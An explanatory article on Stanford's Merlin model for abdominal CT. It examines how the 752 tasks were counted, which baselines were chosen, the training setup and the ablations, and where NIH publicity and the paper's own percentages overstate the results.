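# Merlin's 752 CT tasks and how it compares with specialized tools

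## What is Merlin, and what is a specialized CT tool?

Merlin is an AI model that interprets computed tomography (CT) scans of the abdomen. A team led from Stanford University built it, partly with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and *Nature* published the team's paper on 4 March 2026. Most AI tools for radiology do one job, such as detecting a blood clot or outlining the liver. Merlin is a general model. The team tested it on 752 tasks of six types, from recognizing an enlarged spleen to drafting a report, and compared it with other models on each type.

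### Scans, reports and diagnosis codes

A CT scanner turns an X-ray source around the patient, and a computer converts the measurements into cross-sectional images, or slices, that stack to form a three-dimensional picture of the body. An abdominal scan can have 300 or more slices and shows the liver, gallbladder, spleen, pancreas, kidneys, bowel, large blood vessels, lower spine and the bottom of the lungs. In *Merlin*, the first preprint on the model, Blankemeier, Cohen and colleagues (2024) say that reading a scan often takes 20 minutes. They estimate that Americans have more than 85 million CT scans a year, about a quarter of them of the abdomen.

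The radiologist describes the scan in a report that includes a findings section and an impression section. The findings section describes each organ in turn, including normal ones. (A "finding" is an abnormality visible on the scan, such as fluid around the lungs.) The impression section gives only the points that matter most for treatment. For a patient with pain in the side, the findings section might list a kidney stone, a harmless-looking liver cyst and a normal pancreas, while the impression section might mention only the stone.

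Diagnosis codes come from a different part of the hospital record. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) gives each condition a code, and American hospitals attach these codes to a patient's visit, largely for billing. The codes describe the patient's general health, so many of them record things that can't be seen on an abdominal scan. For example, one code in the Stanford data, V12.55, means that the patient once had a blood clot in the lungs. Because thousands of codes overlap in meaning, the team grouped related codes and treated each group as one condition, called a "phenotype".

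### One dataset and one model per task

Developers of radiology AI have mostly built specialized tools, each trained to answer a single question, such as whether a scan shows a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung). They collect scans, have experts label each one with the answer, and train a network on the labelled scans until it can give the answer itself. Ardila and colleagues built a tool for lung cancer on low-dose chest CT in 2019, Huang and colleagues built one for pulmonary embolism in 2020, and Cao and colleagues published one in 2023 that detects pancreatic cancer on scans taken without contrast dye.

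The cost lies in the labels. Blankemeier and colleagues complain that developers start again from scratch for each new task, even when the body part and the type of scan stay the same, and that every new set of labels uses up expensive clinical time. The approach has still produced a great many devices. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorizations of AI devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of those granted from 2023 to 2025. (They counted authorizations, so an updated version of an old device can appear twice, and an authorized device may sit unused.)

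Developers train a foundation model once on broad data, before they settle on a particular question, and then reuse it for many tasks, with or without further training. The review *Generative AI and foundation models in medical image* states that this lets developers use less data for each new task and quickly reach performance comparable to, though not necessarily better than, that of a task-specific system. Merlin is also a vision-language model, trained on CT scans together with their radiology reports. Its developers also used the diagnosis codes to train it.

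*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, reports that only one product based on a foundation model, made by Aidoc, had FDA clearance as of 2025. Hall (2026) reported in *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc* that the FDA cleared abdominal CT software from the same company in January 2026. That software is based on one foundation model and has 14 cleared indications, meaning uses the FDA permits. It is used for triage, which means moving urgent scans to the front of the queue, a much narrower use than the range of tasks the Stanford team gave Merlin.

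### The people and the money

Louis Blankemeier, then a graduate student at Stanford, submitted the first preprint on 10 June 2024. It had 31 authors, most at Stanford, with others in Wisconsin, São Paulo and Zurich. The version published in *Nature* has 40 authors. Blankemeier and Ashwin Kumar are joint first authors, and Akshay Chaudhari, a Stanford professor of radiology and biomedical data science, is the senior author.

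In 2024, the team first tested Merlin on Stanford scans, two public datasets and 7,000 scans from one other medical center. *Merlin* (2024), the enlarged version of the study, used 44,098 scans from three outside sites, including 6,243 chest scans, and added more comparison models. It kept the same 752 tasks. The team has since released the model, code and dataset, and the project's software page, Stanford MIMI's *Merlin*, has installation instructions.

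Three NIH institutes paid for much of the work. Other support came from the federal health research agency ARPA-H, a federally funded imaging data center and the Promedica Foundation. The team states that no funder took part in the design, analysis or writing. The NIH also publicized the results, so that publicity comes from a funder.

Blankemeier, Chaudhari and a third author, Zhihong Chen, also have a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded the radiology AI company Cognita. *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Acquires Cognita Imaging Inc* (Radiology Partners, 2025) announced the company's sale to a Radiology Partners business four months before the *Nature* paper came out.

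### The Stanford dataset

The team collected consecutive abdominal CT examinations at Stanford's medical center from December 2012 to October 2018. The dataset has 25,528 scans of 18,321 patients, along with the reports and diagnosis codes from the same hospital visits. An examination usually yields several stacks of slices, and the team kept the largest from each, for an average of about 416 slices per scan. Of the chosen stacks, 97% show the portal venous phase, when injected contrast dye makes the liver and its veins stand out.

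Most of the patients in Merlin's training data were sick. About 37% were inpatients when scanned, another 35% came through the emergency department, and only 16% were outpatients. The data therefore include many cases of acute illness and surgery, but relatively few scans of people who felt well.

The team split the scans into three sets. They trained the model on the first, used the second (the validation set) to check versions during development, and kept the third for the final test.

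| Part | Scans | Patients | Slices | Diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 15,331 | 11,010 | 6,387,231 | 1,839,559 |
| Validation | 5,060 | 3,644 | 2,099,217 | 557,927 |
| Test | 5,137 | 3,667 | 2,142,061 | 597,807 |
| Total | 25,528 | 18,321 | 10,628,509 | 2,995,293 |

Many patients had more than one scan. If one scan of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can score well by recognizing that person's anatomy, including old scars, without having learned much about disease. The paper's sentence about this is garbled. Read literally, it rules out several scans of one patient within a single part, but the table lists 15,331 training scans from 11,010 patients. Each patient does appear to be in only one part, because the patient counts for the parts add up to exactly 18,321, the total number of patients, and a patient in two parts would have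 been counted twice.

Tests on the held-back Stanford scans are internal, and tests on scans from other institutions are external. External tests are usually harder because scanners, patients and reporting habits differ between hospitals.

### How to read the scores

The team used different scores for different tasks. The examples here use invented numbers.

Precision and recall apply when a model gives a yes or a no. Suppose 10 of 100 scans show fluid around the lungs. The model raises 12 alarms, and 8 of them are right. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of real cases caught, 8 out of 10, or 0.80. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

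F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example, F1 is 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging all 100 scans. Its recall would be perfect, but its precision would fall to 0.10 and its F1 to 0.18. This holds only when the condition is rare in the test. If 50 of the 100 scans showed fluid, a model with no skill could get an F1 of 0.67 by flagging every scan.

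AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits models that give each scan a number instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that the model scores a random scan with the condition higher than a random scan without it. For example, a model might score two patients with diabetes at 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one patient with diabetes and one without, the model gets only the 0.4 and 0.6 pair in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is different from accuracy, which is the share of all answers that are right. NIH's *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* (2026), a summary for the public, mislabels Merlin's AUROC figures as "accuracy".

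For rare conditions, AUROC can make a model look better than it is, so AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is more informative. It averages precision over all levels of recall. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a rare tumor, and a model ranks 40 healthy scans first, then all 10 tumors, then the remaining healthy scans. Each tumor outranks 950 of the 990 healthy scans, so the AUROC is 0.96. But a doctor working down the list would read 40 healthy scans before reaching the first tumor, and the AUPRC is only about 0.12. That is still far better than guessing, which scores roughly the condition's prevalence, here 0.01. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the condition is.

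The Dice score measures how closely two outlines match. It is twice the volume they share, divided by the sum of their volumes, and it runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). If a radiologist's outline of a spleen covers 100 small cubes of the scan, the model's covers 120, and 90 cubes lie in both, the Dice score is 180/220, or 0.82.

The team often reports Merlin's improvement as a percentage, so the difference between absolute and relative gains matters. When a score rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the absolute gain is 0.10, or ten points, while the relative gain is 20%. Relative gains look largest where the starting score is lowest. For example, a rise from 0.02 to 0.03 is a relative gain of 50%.

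The NIH's press release, *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026), makes Merlin's advantage in predicting chronic disease within five years look larger than it was with the full training data. *Merlin* reports an average AUROC of 0.757, against 0.71 for a comparison model, which is a relative gain of 7% and an absolute gain of about 0.05. The release gives the result as 75% against 68%, a gap of seven points. The NIH may have subtracted the relative gain as if it were absolute, or the 68% may come from another row of the results, since the comparison model scored 0.68 when trained on a tenth of the data. The release also says that training used nearly one million diagnosis codes, about half the number reported in *Merlin*.

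### The claim

The sentence that has most shaped Merlin's reputation comes from the same press release. NIH wrote that, although Merlin is a generalist, it "exceeded or matched the specialist models across all tasks." In the paper, the team makes the slightly stronger claim that Merlin outperforms "carefully chosen single-task baseline models across all tasks".

Thirteen days after the release, NIH published a summary for the public that said Merlin struggled to outline organs and tended to leave findings out of its reports. The two statements give readers very different impressions, although they do not strictly contradict each other, because a model can struggle at a task and still match its rivals if they struggle too.

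A baseline is any model that researchers run on the same test for comparison, so it need not be a specialized tool like those Ardila or Cao built. For report writing, for example, the team compared Merlin with RadFM, which its developers presented as a step towards a generalist model for radiology.

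## What are the 752 tasks, and what was Merlin compared with?

The team counted 31 findings, 692 phenotypes, 2 kinds of matching between scans and reports, 6 chronic diseases to predict five years ahead, 1 report-writing task and 20 anatomical structures to outline:

31 + 692 + 2 + 6 + 1 + 20 = 752

Phenotypes make up 92% of the total.

Three radiologists helped choose 30 of the findings, which vary in size and in how hard they are for a person to spot. These findings include an enlarged spleen, a surgically removed gallbladder, appendicitis and free air (gas that has leaked into the abdominal cavity). The 31st is a spinal fracture, which the team tested on a public dataset called VerSe. In the two matching tasks, Merlin has to pick out the findings section or the impression section that belongs to a given scan. The six chronic diseases are diabetes, hypertension, osteoporosis, chronic kidney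 disease, ischemic heart disease and atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease. The 20 structures are 12 soft organs, counting each kidney separately, and eight parts of the lower spine.

### Why the count overstates the variety

The phenotypes overlap. The team took them from the phecode system, which researchers at Vanderbilt University developed for genetic studies that rely on hospital records. *Evaluating phecodes* (Wei, Bastarache and colleagues, 2017) describes a version with 1,866 phecodes arranged in a hierarchy, where "inflammatory bowel disease", for example, is the parent of "Crohn's disease" and "ulcerative colitis". In that version, 506 phecodes are broader categories and the other 1,360 have nothing below them.

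The Merlin team used this system to group the 16,553 different diagnosis codes in its data into 1,692 phenotypes. When a patient had a specific condition, the team also marked every broader condition above it as present. A patient with Crohn's disease therefore also counts as a positive case of inflammatory bowel disease, and the two conditions are separate tasks.

Some parent and child phenotypes are almost the same task. Wu, Gifford and colleagues found in *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* (2019) that the diagnosis code for essential hypertension, meaning high blood pressure without a single identifiable cause, matched both the phecode "Hypertension" and its child "Essential hypertension". They kept only the narrower match, to preserve detail. The Merlin team's rule adds the broader label back. Most people with high blood pressure have the essential kind, so the two phenotypes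 share most of their positive cases, and a model that scores well on one will almost certainly score well on the other.

Merlin also predicts all 1,692 phenotypes at once, with its output layer for diagnoses producing one number per phenotype for each scan. The team then scored only the phenotypes with more than 20 positive examples in the test set, because a score based on a handful of cases means little. That left 692. (The detailed results table has 691, which would bring the total to 751.) With twice as many test scans, more of the rare phenotypes would have passed the threshold, so the total of 752 tasks depends partly on the size of the test set.

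The team counted some other task types less generously. Report writing counts as one task, although the team scored 13 report sections separately. Matching counts as two, although the team also tested it in reverse, giving Merlin a text and having it find the scan. But the 20 structures count separately, even though one network outlines them all.

None of this distorts the scores, because the team reports each task type separately and never averages over all 752 tasks. The phenotypes also cover a wide range of medicine, including liver, kidney and bowel diseases. But the six task types are a better indication of Merlin's versatility than the total number of tasks.

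### Which tasks needed further training

Merlin can do 725 of the tasks as released (findings, phenotypes and matching). The other 27 (five-year prediction, report writing and outlining) needed further training, and for two of these three types the team also had to add new parts to the model.

The tasks Merlin can do as released fall into two groups. Recognizing findings and matching scans to reports are zero-shot tasks. Merlin compares the embedding of a scan with the embeddings of texts, so nobody has to supply labelled examples of, say, appendicitis. Phenotype prediction needs no further training because Merlin was already trained to do it. Its original training labels included the diagnosis codes of 15,331 scans, grouped into the same 1,692 phenotypes. For this task, Merlin resembles an ordinary supervised model with many outputs.

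For five-year prediction, the team fine-tuned Merlin with one output for each disease. For report writing, it connected Merlin to RadLlama-7B, an existing language model fine-tuned on radiology reports and clinical notes, then trained the connecting layer and about 5% of the language model's parameters. For outlining, it added a decoder, a second network that turns Merlin's compressed representation of the scan into a full-sized map of the organs. A hospital that wanted all six abilities would therefore have to run several models built from Merlin. It wouldn't have to repeat all the training, since the project's software page, *Merlin*, offers ready-made versions for five-year prediction and report writing and links to a separate repository for outlining.

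### The baselines

The table gives the main comparison for each task type.

| Task type | What goes in | What comes out | Score | Test data | Baseline | Kind of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings (31) | A scan, and phrases describing the finding as present or absent | Present or absent | F1 | Stanford test scans and three outside sites; VerSe for spinal fractures | OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP | General image-text models for 2D images |
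| Phenotypes (692) | A scan | A number for each phenotype | AUROC and AUPRC | Stanford test scans | Swin Transformer, ConvNeXt and ResNet networks | Other network designs, trained by the team on the same codes |
| Matching (2) | A scan and a pool of report sections | The sections ranked by similarity | How often the right section comes first | Stanford test scans and 7,000 scans from another center | OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP | General image-text models for 2D images |
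| Five-year prediction (6) | A scan of a patient without the disease | A number for each disease | AUROC | Stanford scans kept out of Merlin's original training | A ResNet network first trained on photographs | Image-only network, trained by the team for this task |
| Report writing (1) | A scan and the name of a report section | The text of that section | Four measures of similarity to the radiologist's text | Stanford scans with their reports | RadFM | Generalist radiology model |
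| Outlining (20) | A scan | An outline of each structure | Dice | 34 scans from the public TotalSegmentator dataset | nnU-Net | Specialist for outlining |

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained OpenCLIP models on up to two billion images from the web, each paired with text, with no particular focus on medicine. BiomedCLIP is more closely related to medicine. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *BiomedCLIP*, trained it on about 15 million figures and their captions from scientific articles, including CT images but also X-rays, microscope slides and statistical charts.

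OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP take flat images, so the Merlin team had to feed them each scan slice by slice and combine the results. OpenCLIP accepts up to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and BiomedCLIP up to 256, while Merlin's text encoder accepts up to 4,096. More than a fifth of the Stanford findings sections are longer than 512 tokens, so OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP couldn't process many of the texts in the matching task in full.

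A general model can be a strong baseline. Zhang and colleagues report that BiomedCLIP beat BioViL, a model built for radiology, at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. That result may not carry over to abdominal CT, because a chest X-ray is a single flat image, much like the figures BiomedCLIP was trained on, while an abdominal CT scan is a stack of hundreds of images.

The Merlin team also built stronger models for comparison. It fine-tuned OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP on the Stanford scans, reports and diagnosis codes, and made versions with an extra layer that learns to merge a scan's slices into one embedding. The versions with this layer recognize findings far better than the original models, though not as well as Merlin, so they are the more informative comparison.

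Some of the tests also compared Merlin with two commercial research models, Microsoft's MedImageInsight and Google's CT Foundation. Both turn medical images into embeddings for other developers to build on, and neither is a tool for a single disease. Google has not explained how it trained CT Foundation or released the model's weights, so the team had to send 25,528 scans to Google's online service and use the embeddings it returned.

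The baselines for phenotypes and five-year prediction are best understood as experimental controls. One phenotype baseline has the same ResNet152 design as Merlin and was trained on the same diagnosis codes, but not on radiology reports, so any difference between the two should come from the reports. The image-only network for five-year prediction was first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on the same patients as Merlin. Comparing it with Merlin shows how much Merlin's original training on scans, codes and reports adds.

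These controls do only one kind of job, so the team has some grounds for calling them "single-task" models. But the team made them to study Merlin, and nobody had spent years refining them into the best available predictor of, say, osteoporosis.

RadFM, described in *Towards Generalist Foundation Model for Radiology by Leveraging Web-scale 2D&3D Medical Data* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), is a generalist like Merlin and in some ways broader. Its developers assembled 15.5 million 2D images and 500,000 3D scans covering more than 5,000 diseases. Many of the 3D scans came from Radiopaedia, a website where clinicians post cases, and had captions instead of full hospital reports. The developers tested the model on five tasks, including report writing.

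The Merlin team chose RadFM for comparison because it generates text and had abdominal CT scans in its training data. The choice was reasonable given the few options, but the comparison was uneven. Merlin was trained to generate reports using Stanford reports and then tested on more of them, while the team describes no such training for RadFM. Some of Merlin's lead could come from its training on Stanford's reporting style.

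### One real specialist

nnU-Net is the only main baseline that researchers developed specifically for the job at hand. It is a system for outlining structures in medical images. Given a new set of scans with expert outlines, it works out suitable settings for itself and trains a network on them. It is specialized in outlining in general, so the same system can handle kidneys, heart chambers or brain tumors once it has examples.

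It is also a hard baseline to beat. Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, ran 19 versions of current outlining models on six public datasets. They found that most of the newer methods failed to beat the original nnU-Net from 2018. (Isensee also led the development of nnU-Net, but the group published its settings and ran every model on the same type of hardware.)

Isensee and colleagues attributed the many claims of progress in the field to poor baselines. For example, U-Mamba's developers had credited its good results to a new kind of layer. When Isensee and colleagues retrained the network without those layers, its average Dice score on a dataset of abdominal organs was 0.890, against 0.891 with the layers. The improvement had come from another part of the network, which the original baseline lacked.

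They also warn against comparing a large new model with the much smaller original nnU-Net. On the same abdominal dataset, the original scored 0.886 and their largest updated version scored 0.897. The Merlin team describes its baseline as nnU-Net's default full-resolution design, which suggests the smaller original, so Merlin may not have been compared with the strongest nnU-Net. Even so, nnU-Net scored slightly higher than Merlin when both were trained on all the training scans.

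### What "specialist" meant in the publicity

NIH wrote in its press release that Merlin beat other tools "in tasks they were specifically built to handle". That phrase fairly describes nnU-Net, although Merlin did not beat it with the full training data. It is wrong for OpenCLIP, which was not built for tasks such as finding fluid around the lungs, and misleading for RadFM, which was built for many tasks.

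The baselines included no FDA-cleared commercial products and no research tools for single diseases, such as the pancreatic cancer detector that Cao and colleagues published in 2023. Results on the 752 tasks therefore can't show whether a hospital would do better with Merlin or with a set of dedicated products. They mainly show that Merlin does better than general models made for 2D images and similar networks that had less varied training.

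The team explains its choice of baselines in the discussion section of *Merlin*, where it lists the "limited number of publicly-available baselines for abdominal CT" as a weakness of the study. It says this shortage, which was worst for vision-language models, makes it hard to judge how its methods compare with others. In the same section, the team also claims that Merlin outperforms single-task models across all tasks, but the choice of baselines supports the more cautious statement.

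### How many scans the team tested

NIH also overstated the size of the test. According to the press release, the team tried Merlin on more than 50,000 abdominal scans it had not seen before. The paper's figures are lower:

| Test scans | Abdomen | Chest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 5,137 | 0 | 5,137 |
| Three outside sites | 37,855 | 6,243 | 44,098 |
| Total | 42,992 | 6,243 | 49,235 |

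The hospitals supplied just under 50,000 test scans, about 43,000 of them abdominal. NIH's later summary for the public repeats the figure of 50,000 abdominal scans but includes public datasets in it. For that figure to be right, the public datasets would have to add about 7,000 abdominal scans. TotalSegmentator contributed 401, and the team used all but 34 of them for training and validation.

The large total also applies to only a few of the tasks. The team used the outside abdominal scans to test the 30 findings, and 7,000 scans from another center to test the matching. It used the chest scans to test 24 chest conditions that are not among the 752 tasks. The team tested all the phenotypes, the five-year predictions and the report writing only on Stanford patients, so 699 of the 752 tasks (93%) had no test outside the hospital where Merlin was trained.

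## How does one model learn six kinds of task?

The team trained Merlin only to predict the diagnosis codes that go with a scan and to match the scan to its own report. Training on codes lets it predict phenotypes, and training on reports lets it compare a scan with any text, from a full report section to a phrase such as "no ascites" (no fluid in the abdominal cavity). For the other three types of task, the team fine-tuned the part of the network that processes images or attached new parts to it.

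### Preparing the scans

Scanners produce images of many sizes, so the team first converted every scan to one format. It put the scans in the same orientation and resampled them, recalculating each image on a grid with points 1.5 mm apart within a slice and slices 3 mm apart. It then cropped or padded each scan to 160 slices of 224 by 224 points. That block measures 33.6 by 33.6 by 48 cm, so a large patient's sides can fall outside it.

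Each prepared scan has about 8 million numbers. An average original scan, with 416 slices of the usual 512 by 512 pixels, has about 109 million. The smaller version needs much less memory but loses detail. A 2 mm kidney stone, for example, can fade into its surroundings. The team expects higher resolution to improve the model.

The numbers record density in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1000 and water is 0. The team mapped the range from −1000 to 1000 onto 0 to 1 and clipped values outside that range. This keeps lung, soft tissue and bone visible together but makes differences within an organ very small. A tumor 40 units darker than the surrounding liver differs from it by only 0.02 on the new scale.

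### The two encoders

Merlin's image encoder is a ResNet152, a convolutional network with 152 layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and records how well each patch matches each filter. Early layers detect edges and textures, and later layers combine them into larger shapes.

The standard ResNet152 takes 2D images. The team took a version already trained on ImageNet photographs and "inflated" it by copying each 2D filter along a third dimension, so that a filter that detected lines in a picture became one that detected surfaces in a scan. Merlin therefore began its CT training with filters that could already detect useful features.

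The encoder shrinks the scan to a grid of 7 by 7 by 10 positions, with 2,048 numbers at each. Each position corresponds to a cube of the body 4.8 cm across, although its numbers also depend on the surrounding tissue. The language model uses this grid to write reports. To compare the scan with text, Merlin condenses it further into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that summarizes the scan.

The text encoder is Clinical Longformer, a language model for long clinical documents. It also produces an embedding of 512 numbers, so Merlin can compare a scan and a report directly. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

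### Learning from diagnosis codes

Merlin gives each of the 1,692 phenotypes a probability, and the hospital record supplies the answers: 1 if the patient received a matching code during that visit, 0 if not. The team used binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities:

L(codes) = −(1/K) Σₖ [ yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ) ]

Here K is 1,692, yₖ is the answer for phenotype k, pₖ is Merlin's probability for it, and log is the natural logarithm. The penalty for a phenotype is largest when Merlin assigns a high probability to the wrong answer. For a patient with diabetes, the penalty for that phenotype is 0.11 if Merlin assigns diabetes a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it assigns 0.1.

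The answers are rough because some conditions leave no trace on an abdominal scan, and a 0 may only mean that nobody entered a code. The team calls this "weak supervision" and relies on the large number of codes to make up for their low quality.

### Learning from reports

Matching needs no labels at all, because hospital records already link each report to its scan. The team used a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which OpenAI had also used for CLIP, the 2021 model that OpenCLIP reproduces. Training proceeds in batches of N scans with their N reports, and the loss is low when each scan is closer to its own report than to the others in the batch:

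L(scan→report) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

In this formula, sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between scan i and report j. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. The fraction in square brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the correct report. CLIP-style training also computes the loss in the other direction, from each report to the scans, and averages the two losses.

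Here is an invented batch of three, with τ set to 0.1:

| | Report A (kidney stone) | Report B (large spleen) | Report C (fluid around the lungs) | Probability of own report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Scan B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Scan C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 1.55 |

The average penalty is 0.65. The same calculation from reports to scans gives 0.61, so the loss for the batch is 0.63. Guessing would give 1.10, the logarithm of 3. Most of the loss comes from scan C, which is closer to the spleen report than to its own report. The next training step therefore moves scan C and report C closer together and pushes scan C away from report B. After many thousands of such steps, the image embedding has to contain much of what radiologists write about, because nothing else separates one report from another.

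### A week on one graphics card

The team trained Merlin on both losses at once. Training took about 160 hours on a single NVIDIA A6000, a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. It made 100 passes through the 15,331 scans, or about 85,000 batches.

Memory limited the batch size to 18. To reach even that, the team stored many numbers at half the usual precision and recomputed intermediate results when needed instead of keeping them all. Using a convolutional network also helped. According to *Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation of 3D Abdominal Vision-Language Model* (2026), which adapted Merlin to liver cancer, most 3D vision-language models use transformers instead, which typically need several graphics cards.

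With a batch of 18 pairs, the model has to tell each scan's report from only 17 wrong ones, and one conspicuous feature, such as a missing kidney, may be enough to pick it out. Larger batches make the matching harder and usually produce better embeddings, so the team lists batch size among the things to improve.

### Splitting reports by organ

A findings section can run to hundreds of words, but the phrases that users later compare with a scan have only a few. The team worried that a model trained on whole reports would perform poorly on short phrases, and that it might match reports using only their most striking sentences.

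The team therefore wrote text-search rules that split each report into 12 anatomical sections, such as "spleen" or "kidneys and ureters". Training alternated between batches with full reports and batches with the sections for a single organ. In a spleen batch, Merlin had to match 18 scans with 18 descriptions of spleens, so it could not rely on a striking remark about another organ, such as the bowel. If the rules failed to find a section, the team used the full report.

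Splitting reports into sections during training improved Merlin's recognition of findings but made retrieval slightly worse. Without splitting, the average F1 for the 30 findings fell from 0.741 to 0.656. Given a scan and 64 findings sections, Merlin put the right section first 69.6% of the time with splitting and 72.6% without it. According to the team, training works best when its texts resemble those in the test. Short sections resemble the phrases that describe findings, while full reports resemble the texts in the retrieval test.

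Splitting also creates a problem for the contrastive loss. Many spleen sections contain little more than the word "normal", so a spleen batch can contain several nearly identical texts. The loss still treats all but one of them as wrong for a given scan. Merlin also has no information about where the spleen is, and compares the spleen text with an embedding of the whole abdomen. Later models address this by outlining the organs first and pairing each organ's part of the scan with its own text. *Organ-Aware Attention Improves CT Triage and Classification* (Dahal, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) credits this approach with better zero-shot scores, citing the model fVLM as an example.

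### What each ingredient adds

To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, the team trained versions of Merlin, each with one part changed, a method called ablation. Dashes mark combinations without a reported score.

| Version | Findings (F1) | Phenotypes (AUROC) | Right findings section out of 64 | Five-year prediction (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 0.741 | 0.812 | 0.696 | 0.757 |
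| No report splitting | 0.656 | 0.814 | 0.726 | 0.757 |
| Reports only | 0.730 | – | 0.692 | 0.758 |
| Codes only | – | 0.801 | – | 0.73 |
| Codes first, then reports | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.561 | – |
| Random starting weights | 0.698 | 0.786 | 0.583 | – |

Starting with a network already trained on photographs helped everywhere the team tested it. 15,331 scans are few for a network of this size, and the edges and textures it learns from photographs of dogs, cars and other everyday things are useful in any image, including CT scans.

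The diagnosis codes added little. Leaving them out lowered the findings score by 0.011 and hardly changed retrieval or five-year prediction. Even the 0.011 drop may be chance, because training runs with identical settings produce slightly different models. Patsatzi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining*, trained Merlin's architecture four times and found that the F1 had a standard deviation of 0.006, so two single runs could easily differ by 0.011. (Kumar and the senior author, Chaudhari, also worked on Merlin.) The 0.085 loss from dropping report splitting is far too large to be chance.

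The Merlin team reaches much the same conclusion in the paper's discussion section, where it attributes the vast majority of the gains to the reports and says that codes may not be worth the added complexity where they are hard to obtain. This is in tension with the paper's emphasis on combining the two sources. Merlin would have no output for phenotypes without codes, but pretraining on them can even hurt performance on other tasks. When the team fine-tuned for five-year prediction with a tenth of the labels, a network pretrained only on codes averaged 0.62, while one pretrained only on photographs averaged 0.68.

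Other labels may be more useful. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained MedImageInsight further on up to 3.5 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic. They were surprised that adding labels to the reports improved the model, given how many reports it already had. Their labels named tubes and lines in the patient's chest, which show up clearly on an X-ray. A billing code for high blood pressure is much less closely related to the image, which may explain the different results.

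The order of training mainly affected retrieval. When the team trained Merlin on codes first and reports afterwards, it found the right section only 56.1% of the time, although its findings score barely changed. The team had kept a small penalty for wrong codes while training on reports, so that the model would not forget what it had learned from the codes.

Developers often alter training images slightly, for example by rotating them or adding noise, so that a model doesn't depend on incidental details. But both a mild and a strong version of this lowered Merlin's findings score. The team suspects that the altered images no longer matched their reports. The strong version included mirror images, which put the liver on the left side of the body while the report still described it on the right. Dahal and colleagues, who trained classifiers on the Merlin dataset, switched off mirroring for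 this reason but kept small rotations and noise.

### Merlin against other kinds of model

The ablations compare Merlin with variants of itself. The team also trained three families of rivals on the Stanford data:

- **2D image-text models.** These were OpenCLIP, BiomedCLIP and ResnetCLIP, a flat version of Merlin with the same text encoder. The team trained them on one random slice per scan.
- **2D models extended to 3D.** These were the same three models with the added layer that merges a scan's slices into one embedding.
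- **Image-only 3D models.** The team trained Swin UNETR, a transformer design for outlining organs, and an inflated ResNet152 without any text. Their exercises included filling in missing parts of a scan and recognizing how far someone had rotated a piece of it.

It added the two commercial research models, MedImageInsight and Google's CT Foundation. Every model then classified the 30 findings and the phenotypes using labelled training scans.

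The team ran this comparison in two ways. In a linear probe, it froze the model and trained only a simple classifier on its embeddings, which tests how much useful information the embeddings contain. In full fine-tuning, it trained the whole image encoder along with the classifier, which tests how good a starting point the model is. The table shows the relative gaps between Merlin and the other models when all the training labels were used.

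| Rival | Findings F1, frozen | Findings F1, fine-tuned | Phenotype AUROC, frozen | Phenotype AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D image-text models | 54.7% | 8.1% | 59.3% | 9.4% |
| 2D models extended to 3D | 32.1% | 18.0% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| Image-only 3D models | 41.1% | 8.1% | 35.8% | 5.3% |
| MedImageInsight | 33.8% | – | 16.6% | – |
| CT Foundation | 5.0% | – | 7.7% | – |

At least two of these percentages are misleading. *Merlin* states that the frozen 2D models had a "54.7% lower" F1, but they scored about 0.42 and Merlin scored 0.641. Their score was therefore about a third lower than Merlin's, or Merlin's was about 50% higher. The AUROC figure has the same problem. If Merlin scored about 0.81, as it did in the main phenotype test, a score 59.3% lower would be 0.33, much worse than guessing. The team must have divided by the rival's score instead of Merlin's in both cases.

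The gaps shrink sharply with fine-tuning, however one calculates them. On findings, the 2D models rose from about 0.42 to between 0.56 and 0.58. The remaining gap of 8.1% implies that Merlin scored roughly 0.62 after fine-tuning, which is no better than its linear probe. The closest rival was the image-only ResNet152, the same type of image encoder as Merlin's. Its F1 was 36.9% behind Merlin's with frozen weights and 3.5% behind after fine-tuning.

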